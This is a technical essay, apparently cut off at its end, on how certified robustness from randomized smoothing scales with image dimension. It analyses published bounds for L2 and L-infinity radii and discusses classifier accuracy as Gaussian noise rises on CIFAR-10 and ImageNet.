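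Gaussian noise attains this rate for p of at least 2, where a fixed σ keeps every change of size 1 detectable. Yang and colleagues say it does so for all p, but this is false for p below 2. A change of L1 norm 1 can be spread evenly over the image, which makes its Euclidean length only 1/√d. Gaussian noise hides such a change unless σ shrinks at the same rate, which also shrinks the L1 radius. Uniform noise on a cube does attain the rate for L1.

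### From a threshold to a linear map

The proof in the appendix has to replace an arbitrary scheme with a linear map, because the cotype inequality applies to sums of vectors and a scheme need not preserve sums. At the start, we know only that inputs within e of each other have images within 2s of each other, and that inputs at least 1 apart have images at least ℓ apart.

The first step moves from distributions to Euclidean geometry. If we take the regions under the graphs of two densities, the volume that belongs to exactly one region is twice the total variation distance. This volume is also the squared Euclidean distance between two functions, one for each region, that equal 1 on their region and 0 elsewhere. The square root of total variation is therefore, up to a constant factor, a distance in a Hilbert space, which is Euclidean space with possibly infinitely many dimensions. The thresholds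 become √(2s) and √ℓ.

The next steps come from research on sketches, which are short random summaries of points that still allow one to estimate the distance between them. Efficient sketches were already known to exist for Lp norms with p up to 2 and to be impossible above 2. To explain such results in general, *Sketching and Embedding are Equivalent for Norms* (Andoni, Krauthgamer and Razenshteyn, 2014) showed that a good sketch yields a threshold map into a Hilbert space, and that such a map yields a linear one. A useful smoothing scheme provides the threshold map without a sketch, so Yang and colleagues can reuse the step from the threshold map to the linear map.

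That half begins by taking another square root of all distances and keeping the map only on a net, a set of well-separated inputs chosen so that every other input is close to at least one of them. An extension theorem then extends the map to the whole space so that output distances grow no faster than the square root of input distances. Averaging over all inputs makes the distance between the images of x and y depend only on x − y. Finally, Bochner's theorem, which represents certain functions as mixtures of waves, turns the averaged map into a probability distribution over directions r. The numbers r · x are linear in x and preserve enough information about the norm of x to give a linear map into L0.99, the space defined by the Lp formula with p = 0.99.

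The distortion of this map, the ratio of its greatest to its least stretching, is at most on the order of (s/ℓ)^(1/4)/e. L0.99 also has a bounded cotype 2 constant, so any linear map into it from a space with cotype 2 constant C has distortion at least on the order of C. Combining the two bounds gives the theorem.

The condition on s/ℓ comes from the net. Replacing two inputs with their nearest neighbours in the net can use up much of the gap between the two thresholds. To keep part of that gap, Yang and colleagues require √ℓ to be at least nine times √(2s), so s/ℓ can be at most 1/162. Since ℓ never exceeds 1, the proof covers top-class probabilities only up to about 0.506, which is nearly a tie, whereas the images that count towards certified accuracy at a large radius have almost unanimous votes. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe their result as a barrier to any nontrivial certified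 accuracy at L-infinity radii of the order of 1/√d, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

### A direct argument with explicit constants

A shorter argument, which is not in the papers, extends to votes that are less closely tied and gives a numerical value for the constant. It still uses the averaging and Bochner's theorem, but not the net.

The proof uses a grid over the input space with spacing e, slightly reduced if necessary so that 1/e is a whole number and one step stays inside the certified radius. For a shift v of whole steps, let T(v) be the total variation distance between q_x and q_(x+v), averaged over all grid points x. The first condition gives T(v) ≤ 2s when no coordinate moves by more than one step. The second gives T(v) ≥ ℓ when a single coordinate moves by 1/e steps. Total variation is a squared Euclidean distance, so by Bochner's theorem T(v) equals the average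 of 1 − cos(v · θ) for some random list θ of d angles.

Now fix θ, write a_j for sin²(θ_j/2), and let A be the sum of the a_j. Consider a random small shift in which each coordinate stays put with probability one half and moves one step up or down with probability one quarter each. The average of 1 − cos(v · θ) over these shifts is 1 minus the product of all the factors 1 − a_j, so it is at least 1 − exp(−A). For the long shift in coordinate j, 1 − cos(v · θ) is at most 2 × min(1, a_j/e²). Averaged over the d coordinates, this is at most 2 × min(1, A/(d × e²)), which for every A is no larger than

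2 × (1 − exp(−A)) / (1 − exp(−d × e²)).

Averaging over θ gives ℓ ≤ 4s/(1 − exp(−d × e²)). When 4s is below ℓ, it follows that

e ≤ √(ln(1/(1 − 4s/ℓ))) / √d.

For other Lp norms, the bound is larger by a factor of d^(1/p).

A scheme for ImageNet images with an advantage ℓ of 0.9 cannot certify an L-infinity radius above 0.97/255 at p1 = 0.7, where s is 0.2. Gaussian noise with the same advantage has σ = 0.30 and certifies a radius of 0.10/255, so the bound may be several times too large.

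Some restriction on s/ℓ is unavoidable, because noise that leaves the image untouched in a quarter of the copies and completely obscures it in the rest has an advantage of 0.25 and certifies an unlimited radius at s = 0.25. The direct argument works only up to s = ℓ/4, so for an advantage close to 1 it covers p1 up to about 0.75. For p1 = 0.99, the evidence that the certified radius shrinks comes from the results for noise that is the same at every input.

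### Noise that varies with the input, and many classes

The proof by Yang and colleagues uses only the distances between pairs of distributions. Unlike the proof by Blum and colleagues, it allows the noise to have a different shape at each input, so q_(x+v) need not be a shifted copy of q_x. The averaging step produces the uniformity that the scheme may lack. The theorem therefore still applies if a designer makes the noise wider for some images, narrower for others, or correlated with their content. It also covers the Wulff crystal distributions that the same paper recommends.

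However, the definition requires the radius e to hold at every input. The inputs include all lists of d numbers, nearly all of which look like static and many of which contain values outside the range from 0 to 1. This makes no difference for noise of a fixed shape, because the radius for a given p1 is the same everywhere. But if the noise depends on the input, the radius could be large at ordinary photographs and tiny elsewhere, and the theorem would limit only the tiny radius.

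The definition also assumes two classes, which doesn't limit the result for the usual certificate. That certificate must hold for every base classifier, including one that uses only two of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and the usual procedure already sets p2 to 1 − p1. Yang and colleagues argue that the result also applies to certificates with separate values of p1 and p2, because current methods take the two most likely classes and bound the change in each separately. They leave open whether a method that treated all classes jointly could do better.

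### Telling apart images that differ in one value

The second condition applies to every pair of inputs at distance 1 or more. In L-infinity, two images are that far apart even if they differ only in one colour value of one pixel, which is fully dark in one image and fully bright in the other. The cotype calculation relies on these pairs, since each of its unit coordinate vectors changes a single value.

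For Gaussian noise we can calculate how well such pairs survive. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use the formula

total variation distance = erf(‖v‖₂ / (2√2 × σ)),

where erf is the error function, another way of writing the normal CDF. The table applies it to ImageNet images with σ = 3.2, the smallest noise level at which 100,000 unanimous votes certify an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

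| Change to the image | L2 length | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| One value, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| One pixel, from black to white | 1.7 | 0.21 |
| A patch of 7 by 7 pixels, from black to white | 12.1 | 0.94 |
| All values, by 8/255 | 12.2 | 0.94 |
| All values, by 1 | 388 | 1, to within about 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ |

Someone who sees one noisy copy of the input and has to judge whether a single value has changed from 0 to 1 will be right 56% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. If every value has changed by 1, they will almost never be wrong.

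This noise leaves large differences between images intact, but its advantage ℓ is only 0.12 because ℓ is defined as the worst case over all pairs. At that value, the proof by Yang and colleagues covers p1 only up to 0.5008. At the noise levels common in experiments, ℓ is much higher: 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 0.68 for σ = 0.5 and 0.38 for σ = 1.

Noise at σ = 3.2 hides the state of a single value, but the noisy copies still contain enough information to separate two known images that differ over a moderately large area. The table therefore does not support a conclusion as strong as the one in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022), which describes earlier work as having shown that the variance needed for high-dimensional images leads to a trivial classifier.

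Yang and colleagues defend their condition as "a very mild assumption". The classifier that separates x from y can be any function, and nobody has to find or train it. If the advantage of even the best such classifier tends to zero, no statistical test can separate the two inputs after smoothing, so no smoothed classifier can confidently assign them to different classes. This reasoning is correct for a single pair. The condition is also weaker than accuracy, because a classifier that recognises dogs has to work on photographs it has never seen, whereas the test in the definition can be built with exact knowledge of both images.

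But an image classifier needs to separate only inputs that belong to different classes. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a single value changes from dark to bright, and defences against L0 attacks are designed to ignore such changes. The condition is reasonable for data in which one value can matter a great deal, such as blood tests, where a single measurement can decide a diagnosis. For photographs, it requires a sensitivity that the task rarely needs, and each value matters less as the resolution rises.

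A weaker condition still limits the radius. Suppose a scheme only has to distinguish images made of uniform grey patches, each 7 by 7 pixels, when at least one patch differs by 1. An ImageNet image has 1,024 such patches, so these images form a 1,024-dimensional space with its own L-infinity norm. Both the theorem and the direct argument apply to this space unchanged. The limit on the radius now falls with the square root of the number of patches (32) instead of √d (388).

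At an advantage of 0.9 and p1 = 0.7, the direct argument then allows an L-infinity radius of up to 11.8/255, so it no longer rules out 8/255. Ordinary Gaussian noise meets the weaker condition with σ = 3.7 instead of 0.30, which raises the radius it certifies at p1 = 0.7 from 0.10/255 to 1.3/255.

In this version, the relevant dimension is the number of regions whose brightness a classifier must be able to judge separately. That number grows with resolution if the classifier has to use the finer details in larger images, and the certified radius then has to shrink. If the classifier needs only the same coarse features at every resolution, the number stays fixed and the argument does not imply that the radius shrinks.

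## Whether the L2 radius shrinks with dimension too

The limits so far concern norms with p above 2. For L2, whether the radius shrinks depends on whether we fix the noise per pixel or the length of the whole noise vector as the image grows. Cohen and colleagues' formula for Gaussian noise gives a radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(p1), which does not contain the dimension d, and Kumar and colleagues treat p = 2 as the case without a curse of dimensionality. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, prove an upper bound on the L2 radius with √d in the denominator. The bound and the formula are both correct, though later papers cite the bound as proof that L2 certificates shrink too.

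### The bound and its proof

The theorem covers every continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin, meaning that the noise vectors z and −z are equally likely. This family is much larger than the independent noise that Kumar and colleagues studied. The coordinates may depend on one another, and the family includes distributions whose contours are spheres, cubes or L1 balls.

Let R be the radius of the ball around the origin that contains the noise with probability p1/(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷), which is only very slightly more than p1. The certified L2 radius r then satisfies

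r < 5R/√d.

To prove this, Wu and colleagues construct a base classifier that returns the winning class on part of a ball cut off by a flat boundary, and a perturbation perpendicular to that boundary. The argument can start with a single noise vector of length at most R and a random direction u. In high dimensions, the vector's component along u is nearly normal with a standard deviation of at most R/√d, so it exceeds 5R/√d with a probability of only about three in ten million.

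The same is true of every noise vector in the ball. Averaging over the noise shows that for at least one direction u, less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the noise in the ball has a component along u above 5R/√d. Let f return class A on the part of the ball around x where the component along u is at most 5R/√d, and another class everywhere else. Class A has a probability of at least p1 at x. If the probability is above p1, we can trim the region until it is exactly p1, because the noise is continuous.

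Finally, once the input moves by 5R/√d in the direction u, a noisy copy can land in A's region only if the noise has a component of zero or less along u. By symmetry this happens half the time, so A no longer has a majority.

### Gaussian noise cancels the √d

The squared length of a Gaussian noise vector is a sum of d independent squares with mean σ², so the length is close to σ√d. It varies by only about 0.7σ from copy to copy, whatever the dimension. The ball that contains 99% of the noise therefore has nearly the same radius as the one that contains half of it, and R is about σ√d in both cases. Substituting this into the bound gives

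r < 5σ, approximately.

The √d in R cancels the one in the denominator. For the cap to fall as 1/√d, R has to stay the same as d grows, so σ must fall as 1/√d.

In their numerical comparison with earlier bounds, Wu and colleagues set σ = 1/√d and p1 = 0.999. The noise vector then has length about 1, whatever the dimension. The table shows the formulas' results for this choice and for σ fixed at 0.25.

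| Held fixed | Test set | σ | L2 radius from Gaussian noise | Cap of Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise per pixel value | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| Noise per pixel value | ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.26 |
| Total noise length | CIFAR-10 | 0.018 | 0.056 | 0.094 |
| Total noise length | ImageNet | 0.0026 | 0.0080 | 0.013 |

A noise length of 1 is far below anything used in practice. On ImageNet it changes a typical pixel value by less than one intensity step, while experiments normally use a σ between 0.25 and 1.0. The radius in the last two rows shrinks by a factor of seven because the noise shrinks by the same factor.

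Holding the noise's length fixed makes sense for some data, such as vectors rescaled to Euclidean length 1, because noise with a fixed σ would eventually overwhelm the signal as d grows. But an image's length grows with √d. If the root mean square of the pixel values is 0.5, an image has length 28 on CIFAR-10 and 194 on ImageNet, so noise of length 1 gets weaker relative to the image.

### How tight the cap is

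The constant 5 comes from the proof and does not depend on how decisive the vote is. The caps that Kumar and colleagues proved for p = 2 depend on p1. The next table compares the caps for an ImageNet image with two classes.

| p1 | L2 radius from Gaussian noise | Wu and colleagues, symmetric noise | Kumar and colleagues, independent noise | Kumar and colleagues, generalized Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
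| 0.75 | 0.67σ | 5.0σ | 1.4σ | 2.4σ |
| 0.99 | 2.3σ | 5.0σ | 7.1σ | 4.3σ |
| 0.999 | 3.1σ | 5.0σ | 22σ | 5.3σ |

The values for Wu and colleagues assume that the noise has length close to σ√d. Kumar and colleagues' cap for independent noise is lower than these values until p1 reaches 0.98. The usual procedure cannot report a radius of 5σ or more, because 100,000 unanimous votes establish only 3.81σ. Wu and colleagues' bound no longer applies once p1 exceeds 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷, but establishing such a p1 would take about 14 million unanimous votes.

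We can tighten the bound, in a step that is not in the sources, by replacing 5 with a smaller number t and 5 × 10⁻⁷ with the probability that a normal variable exceeds t standard deviations. The proof works as long as t is above Φ⁻¹(p1). When the length of the noise is nearly always close to σ√d, R hardly changes, so the cap approaches σ × Φ⁻¹(p1), the radius that Gaussian noise certifies. Symmetric independent noise with a fixed distribution and finite variance has such a length in high dimensions, by the law of large numbers. So does uniform noise in a ball. None of these distributions can therefore certify a noticeably larger radius against L2 attacks on large images than Gaussian noise with the same σ.

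Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) report a result consistent with this in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*. They study noise whose density falls off exponentially with a power of its Euclidean length, a family that includes the Gaussian. Their formula for the certified radius converges to the Gaussian one as d increases.

Heavy-tailed noise can make the cap too loose to be useful. For independent Cauchy noise with median absolute value γ, the length of the noise vector grows in proportion to d instead of √d. On ImageNet at p1 = 0.99, the cap is above 100,000γ, but by the Fisher information formula, a perturbation spread evenly over the image changes the worst-case vote at an L2 length of about 3.3γ.

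Wu and colleagues also prove a second bound, 5R_x/√d, in which the radius R_x depends on both the individual input and the noise distribution. At fixed σ and p1, R_x must grow at least in proportion to √d, because otherwise the bound would eventually fall below the radius that Gaussian noise certifies, and so would be false. They evaluated this bound on 100 random CIFAR-10 images for a classifier trained on noisy images. *Completing the Picture* reports that the gap between the certified radius and the upper bounds is small on real data. A better black-box certificate could therefore add little for the same noise, although the true robust radius may be much larger.

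### Papers that report a falling L2 radius

In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) start from the bound of Wu and colleagues. They write that the L2 robustness from smoothing diminishes at a rate of 1/√d. To counter this, they propose smoothing two smaller copies of the image separately. Their graph of the decline uses σ = 1/√d, which holds the total noise length fixed.

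Their own experiments hold σ fixed and do not show this decline. With ordinary smoothing and base classifiers trained on noisy images, the average certified L2 radius of correctly classified images rose from 0.43 on CIFAR-10 to 0.48 on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, and from 0.54 to 0.73 at σ = 0.5. With training that also penalises a network for giving different answers on different noisy copies of an image, the average went from 0.55 to 0.52 at σ = 0.25, and from 0.74 to 0.79 at σ = 0.5. A decline at the rate of 1/√d would have reduced the 0.43 on CIFAR-10 to 0.06 on ImageNet. The two datasets also differ in their classes and networks, so these averages cannot isolate the effect of dimension, but a sevenfold drop would be hard to miss.

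*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* proves that L2 certificates collapse for noise that is uniform in a ball of fixed radius. It considers a base classifier f that returns the same class almost everywhere, so the vote under the noise is unanimous and moving the input cannot change it. But a certificate based on that vote alone must hold even if f returns another class everywhere outside the ball. Its lower bound on the winning class's probability after a perturbation is therefore the share of the ball that overlaps with its shifted copy, which tends to zero as the dimension d grows.

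If the ball has radius 1 and the perturbation has length 0.1, the overlap is 0.6% of the ball's volume for a CIFAR-10 image and about 10⁻⁸³ of it for an ImageNet image. But most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so noise from this ball has a length of about 1, and σ is again 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0026 for ImageNet. To keep σ at 0.25, the ball needs a radius of 13.9 on CIFAR-10 and 97 on ImageNet, and the overlap is then 84% for both. At fixed σ, a unanimous vote under uniform ball noise certifies an L2 radius of 1.35σ on either kind of image.

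According to the same paper, earlier work showed that the largest certifiable radius for a given distribution shrinks to zero as the dimension increases. This is true for Lp norms with p above 2, but the paper defines attacks by their L2 norm, for which Gaussian noise with a fixed σ is a counterexample.

The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) correctly describes the Gaussian L2 radius as independent of d and the radii for p above 2 as decreasing with d. However, its formula for the general limit, min(1, d^(1/2 − 1/p)), reverses the sign of the exponent. As printed, the limit would fall with d for p below 2 and stay constant for p above 2, the opposite of what follows from cotype.

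### L2 beside larger p

Wu and colleagues extend their first bound to Lp norms with p above 2, for noise with spherical contours. Such noise looks the same from every direction, so u can point toward a corner of the cube. A perturbation of Euclidean length 5R/√d in that direction changes each value by 5R/d, and the bound becomes

r_p < 5R / d^(1 − 1/p).

At fixed σ, this falls at the same rate as the Gaussian certificate, 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), because R contains a factor of √d that offsets the apparently faster decline. The bracketed factors in the table give the reduction from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, which has 49 times as many values per image. All rates are for Gaussian noise with p1 held fixed.

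| Norm | Radius at fixed σ | Radius at fixed total noise length |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Constant (1) | 1/√d (7) |
| L4 | 1/d^(1/4) (2.6) | 1/d^(3/4) (18.5) |
| L-infinity | 1/√d (7) | 1/d (49) |
| Any p above 2 | 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) | 1/d^(1 − 1/p) |

Even when the L2 radius stays constant, it is a smaller fraction of a larger image's L2 norm. With σ = 0.25 and p1 = 0.999, the radius of 0.77 is 2.8% of the norm of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.4% of the norm of an ImageNet image, for the typical pixel values assumed above. The L-infinity radius falls by the same factor of seven if an attacker spreads the change evenly over all values.

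The extension does not need spherical contours if we allow a slightly weaker constant. This variation is also not in the sources. Choose u at random from the corner directions only. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the tails of a sum with random signs, the component along u of any noise vector in the ball exceeds 5R/√d with a probability of less than 4 × 10⁻⁶. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so for every continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin,

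r_∞ < 5R/d,

where R is now the radius of the ball that contains the noise with probability p1/(1 − 4 × 10⁻⁶).

This cap depends only on the length of typical noise vectors, so enormous values in a few noisy copies cannot raise it, though they can satisfy the variance bound of Blum and colleagues. Suppose the root mean square noise over an ImageNet image is at most 0.25 in 99.1% of copies. At p1 = 0.99, the certified L-infinity radius is then below 0.82/255, however large the noise is in the remaining copies and however the coordinates depend on one another. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 certifies 0.38/255 at the same p1.

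## Whether larger noise destroys accuracy

The noise theorems show that certifying the same L-infinity radius on larger images requires the noise level σ to grow in proportion to √d, where d is the number of input values. Blum and colleagues claim without proof that this noise will eventually dominate the image. Their claim also depends on the premise that no classifier can stay accurate while the noise grows that fast. This premise is false for enlarged copies of the same picture. For real photographs, whether it holds depends on how much fine detail the task needs.

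### Averaging blocks of pixels

Cohen and colleagues show a hummingbird photograph at 56 and 224 pixels a side, both with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognise in the large noisy image but not in the small one. Neighbouring pixels in the large image have nearly the same colour but independent noise, so averaging over a group of them cancels much of the noise.

Doubling an image's side length can let a smoothed classifier tolerate twice the noise, which can be proved by construction. A smoothed classifier for small images, with base classifier f and noise level σ, can be extended to images with twice the side length by averaging the colour of each 2 by 2 block of pixels before applying f. The average of four independent normal variables has half their standard deviation, so noise of level 2σ on the large image becomes noise of level σ after averaging. The base classifier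 therefore receives the same distribution of noisy images as before. Every class keeps its share of the votes, and the L2 radius doubles because the noise level has doubled.

The L-infinity radius stays the same because doubling the side multiplies d by four and √d by two, which cancels the gain in the L2 radius. The same holds for larger blocks, and the table gives the results for p1 = 0.99.

| Image side | Values (d) | σ | L2 radius | L-infinity radius |
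|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 2.7/255 |
| 64 | 12,288 | 0.5 | 1.16 | 2.7/255 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 1.0 | 2.33 | 2.7/255 |
| 224 | 150,528 | 1.75 | 4.07 | 2.7/255 |

Averaging cancels independent noise but not a change that an attacker applies evenly, so it does not increase the L-infinity radius. If every value in the large image rises by e, so does every block average.

The proof works for any photograph and its averaged version, so the large image need not be an enlarged copy of the small one. Therefore, if σ can rise with the side length, increasing the resolution of a fixed set of labelled photographs cannot lower the best achievable certified accuracy at a given L-infinity radius. If certified accuracy falls from one data set to another, either the task is harder or σ did not rise with the side length.

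Averaging does not offset the increase for every type of noise. For uniform noise on a cube, Kumar and colleagues find that σ must grow in proportion to d, rather than √d, to keep the same L-infinity radius. Doubling the image's side length then requires four times the noise, and averaging only halves it. The averaged image is twice as noisy as the original small image, so after enough doublings even enlarged copies become unrecognisable.

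### Resized CIFAR-10 images

The resizing experiment of Blum and colleagues is evidence about accuracy as well as about the certificate. When they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64 pixels a side and doubled σ from 0.12 to 0.24, the network reached similar accuracy. They scaled everything else to match, including the L2 length of the training perturbations, which grew from 0.435 to 0.87 (an L-infinity radius of 2/255 at every size). The network was a ResNet-110 with a final layer that adapts to the input size, and it had no built-in averaging step.

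Blum and colleagues present these curves as support for their theorem, but the curves are also evidence against the claim that the noise will dominate. In this experiment, the classifier did not become trivial even though the noise grew exactly as fast as the theorem requires.

The averaging proof implies the same for much larger enlargements. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier is correct on 47% of test images at σ = 1.0, and it certifies an L2 radius of 1.5, or an L-infinity radius of 6.9/255, for 14%. If we enlarged the test images to 224 pixels a side by repeating pixels, a classifier that first averaged the blocks would still be correct on 47% at σ = 7 and certify the same L-infinity radius for 14%. That accuracy is well above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, even though the noise has a standard deviation of seven times the range from black to white.

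Kumar and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images to 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 pixels. They added noise to each shrunken image and then repeated its pixels to restore it to 32 by 32, so that every network had the same number of parameters. They trained a separate ResNet-110 for each combination of resolution and noise level and certified 500 test images.

With σ fixed at 0.12, the certified radius rose with resolution, even for norms with p above 2. The networks classified noisy copies of larger images so much more consistently that the increase in p1 outweighed the division by a power of d. This rise cannot continue, because 100,000 noisy copies cannot establish a value of Φ⁻¹(p1) above 3.81. Going from 8 to 32 pixels a side divides the L-infinity radius by four unless p1 improves, so Φ⁻¹(p1) must grow at least fourfold to compensate. The radius can therefore rise only for images whose p1 at 8 pixels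 is below about 0.83. Once all the noisy copies of an image receive the same label, each further doubling of the side at the same σ halves the reported L-infinity radius.

An appendix to the same paper gives more direct evidence of how much noise the networks can handle. The highest noise level at which Kumar and colleagues could certify the median test image was 0.12 for images 8 pixels on a side, 0.25 for 16 and 0.5 for 32. It doubled each time the side length doubled, as the averaging argument predicts. The match is coarse because they tested only these three levels and 1.0. However, their images gained real detail with resolution, unlike those of Blum and colleagues.

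### CIFAR-10 against ImageNet

Kumar and colleagues call this set-up "an artificial scenario". They argue that people typically use high-resolution data for tasks they could not do accurately at low resolution. To test this, they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25, using certificates released by Cohen and colleagues. The L2 radius of the median image was not substantially larger for ImageNet, and the radii for larger p fell almost as fast as the formula predicts for a constant p1.

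In the tables published by Cohen and colleagues, their classifier with σ = 0.25 certifies 61% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 0.25 and 42% at 0.5, so the median radius is about 0.4, or 1.8/255 in L-infinity. On ImageNet, their classifier certifies 49% of images at 0.5, so the median is just below 0.5, or 0.3/255 in L-infinity. The median L-infinity radius is therefore five to six times smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, whereas it would be seven times smaller if p1 were constant.

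Holding σ fixed makes a large decline unavoidable, though. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, sampling caps the L-infinity radius on ImageNet at 0.63/255, however easy the photographs are to recognise. This is about a third of the CIFAR-10 median. Kumar and colleagues accept that the L-infinity radius would stay constant if σ could grow with √d while p1 stayed the same. We therefore need to know how accuracy on ImageNet changes when σ rises.

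### Accuracy as the noise rises

Results for σ up to 1.0 are available for ordinary networks trained on noisy images and for an existing diffusion model combined with an existing image classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduced this combination. The table gives the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right, without requiring any certified radius. The paper lists its results by certified radius, so the noise levels in the last column are inferred from the largest radius that each level can certify.

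| σ | CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77% | 67% | 82.8% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 57% | 77.1% |
| 1.0 | 47% | 44% | 60.0% |

When σ rises from 0.25 to 1.0, the networks of Cohen and colleagues keep 61% of their accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 66% on ImageNet. ImageNet images have 49 times as many values but are hardly more resistant to noise. If they were enlarged CIFAR-10 images, σ = 1.0 would be equivalent to σ = 0.14 at the original size. The CIFAR-10 classifier is still correct on 83% of images at σ = 0.12, so raising σ to 1.0 on the enlarged images would have reduced accuracy only a little.

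This is probably because ImageNet's classes depend on detail that averaging removes. Many are dog breeds, which can differ in coat texture or ear shape. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels would cancel most of the noise, but it would also shrink the picture to 32 pixels wide and remove these features. A classifier that relies on them has to use smaller groups of pixels, where less of the noise cancels.

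The comparison is consistent with this explanation but cannot prove it, because ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes and the two networks have different designs. A cleaner test would use the same ImageNet photographs at 56, 112 and 224 pixels a side, with σ raised in proportion. The experiment with shrunken CIFAR-10 images is similar, but it only goes up to 32 pixels a side.

Carlini and colleagues' system is far more accurate than the 2019 network at every noise level. Most of this advantage comes from a better classifier rather than greater resistance to noise. The classifier alone correctly labels 88.6% of ImageNet images without noise. When σ rises from 0.25 to 1.0, the system keeps 72% of its accuracy, only slightly more than the older network's 66%. Its accuracy also falls faster as noise increases, by 5.7 percentage points when σ rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and by 17.1 when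 σ rises from 0.5 to 1.0.

A diffusion model normally removes noise in hundreds of small steps, which produces the sharpest images when it generates a picture from nothing. But Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate when the model estimated the clean image in a single step. They suggest that the first estimate can already draw on all the information in the noisy image, and that later steps can only destroy some of it because each adds a little new noise. In the many-step process, the denoiser also determines how missing parts of the picture are filled in, which is partly the classifier's job. A denoiser can use what it has learned about photographs in general to interpret a noisy one, but it cannot recover detail that the noise has erased.

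### Training for noise

A classifier can have low accuracy under noise even when the noise has not erased the relevant detail. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise almost always moves an image far from the original, so at a moderately high σ the noisy images barely overlap with an ordinary training set. Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on noisy images for this reason. They also found that the training noise should match the certification noise, and that too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

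Lin and colleagues got poor results from a CIFAR-10 network trained only on clean images. Certified accuracy also drops sharply on ImageNet when the network is trained without noise. Networks trained with and without noise are tested on the same images with the same noise, so the difference in accuracy is due to the networks.

Measured accuracy is only a lower bound on the accuracy achievable on noisy images. At σ = 1.0 on ImageNet, this bound rose from 44% in 2019 to 60% in 2022, although the noise and the theorem behind the certificate did not change.

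### From accuracy to a certificate

A large radius requires more than a correct majority. At σ = 1.0, the classifier of Carlini and colleagues correctly classifies 60.0% of ImageNet images, but it certifies only 29.5% at an L2 radius of 2.0 and 13.1% at 3.0. These correspond to L-infinity radii of 1.3/255 and 2.0/255. Certifying them requires p1 above 0.977 and 0.9987, respectively.

Carlini and colleagues write that their system is seven percentage points behind the best earlier method at an L2 radius of 3.0, but their table shows a gap of about ten, with the earlier method at 23.4%. That method was less accurate overall, at 49.8%, so its votes must have been more decisive on the images it got right. A system can therefore be more accurate under noise but less decisive. On CIFAR-10, too, the denoised system leads at small radii but falls behind at an L2 radius of 1.0, where it scores 32.1%,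 or 35.5% after fine-tuning, against 39.8% for the best earlier method.

The number of samples may explain part of the gap on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy copies of each image. At the usual failure probability of 0.1%, an image is certified at a radius of 3.0σ only if at most three copies get a different label. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 copies, which raises that limit to about a hundred.

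All these experiments stop at σ = 1.0, while 8/255 on ImageNet needs a σ of at least 3.2 with 100,000 copies. If each further doubling of the noise lowered the denoised system's accuracy by 17 points, as the last one did, its accuracy at σ = 3.2 would be about 31%, and only images with a unanimous vote would count as certified. This is a rough extrapolation from three noise levels, and the true accuracy could be much lower or somewhat higher. Carlini and colleagues note that a diffusion model can handle other noise levels without retraining, so measuring accuracy at σ = 3.2 would not require a new denoiser.

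### How coarse an image can still be recognised

For Gaussian noise, the averaging argument separates the effect of image size from the effect of the task. The calculation below is not in the papers. Let m be the side length of a reduced version of the image, and suppose that a classifier gives the right class with probability p1 when the reduced version has noise of level s. The original image, with n pixels a side, can then have noise of level s × n/m. A colour image has 3n² values, so √d is n√3, and the certified L-infinity radius is

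s × Φ⁻¹(p1) / (m√3).

The full image size n cancels, so the radius depends only on how small a version of the image one can use, how much noise that version can have, and how decisive the vote is. Classifiers that work directly on the full image may do better, so the formula gives an achievable radius rather than a maximum.

With s = 0.25 and p1 = 0.99, a radius of 8/255 requires a classifier that can recognise the object in a picture of about 11 by 11 pixels. If all 100,000 votes agree, the picture can be 17 by 17. A person can probably tell a ship from a horse at that size, but not one breed of terrier from another.

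The theorems determine the L-infinity radius that a given vote certifies. With Gaussian noise at σ = 1.0 and p1 = 0.99, that radius is 1.5/255 on ImageNet. A better network cannot increase it, but can bring more photographs up to p1 = 0.99 or reach that value with more noise, and the theorems limit neither improvement.

Two known photographs that differ by 0.3 in root mean square can still be told apart at σ = 18, the noise level at which a score gap of 0.5 certifies a radius of 8/255. A single noisy copy is enough to identify the original 99.9% of the time. Experiments are needed to determine how much noise a classifier can withstand on unfamiliar photographs.

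## Certificates that use more than the vote count

The classifiers that limit the black-box radius, such as the day-or-night rule, may share only p1 and p2 with a trained network. Measuring one more property of the network can rule them out. In theory, the extra measurement removes the √d limit on the L-infinity radius, but in experiments it has increased certified accuracy by only a few percentage points.

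### How a second measurement helps

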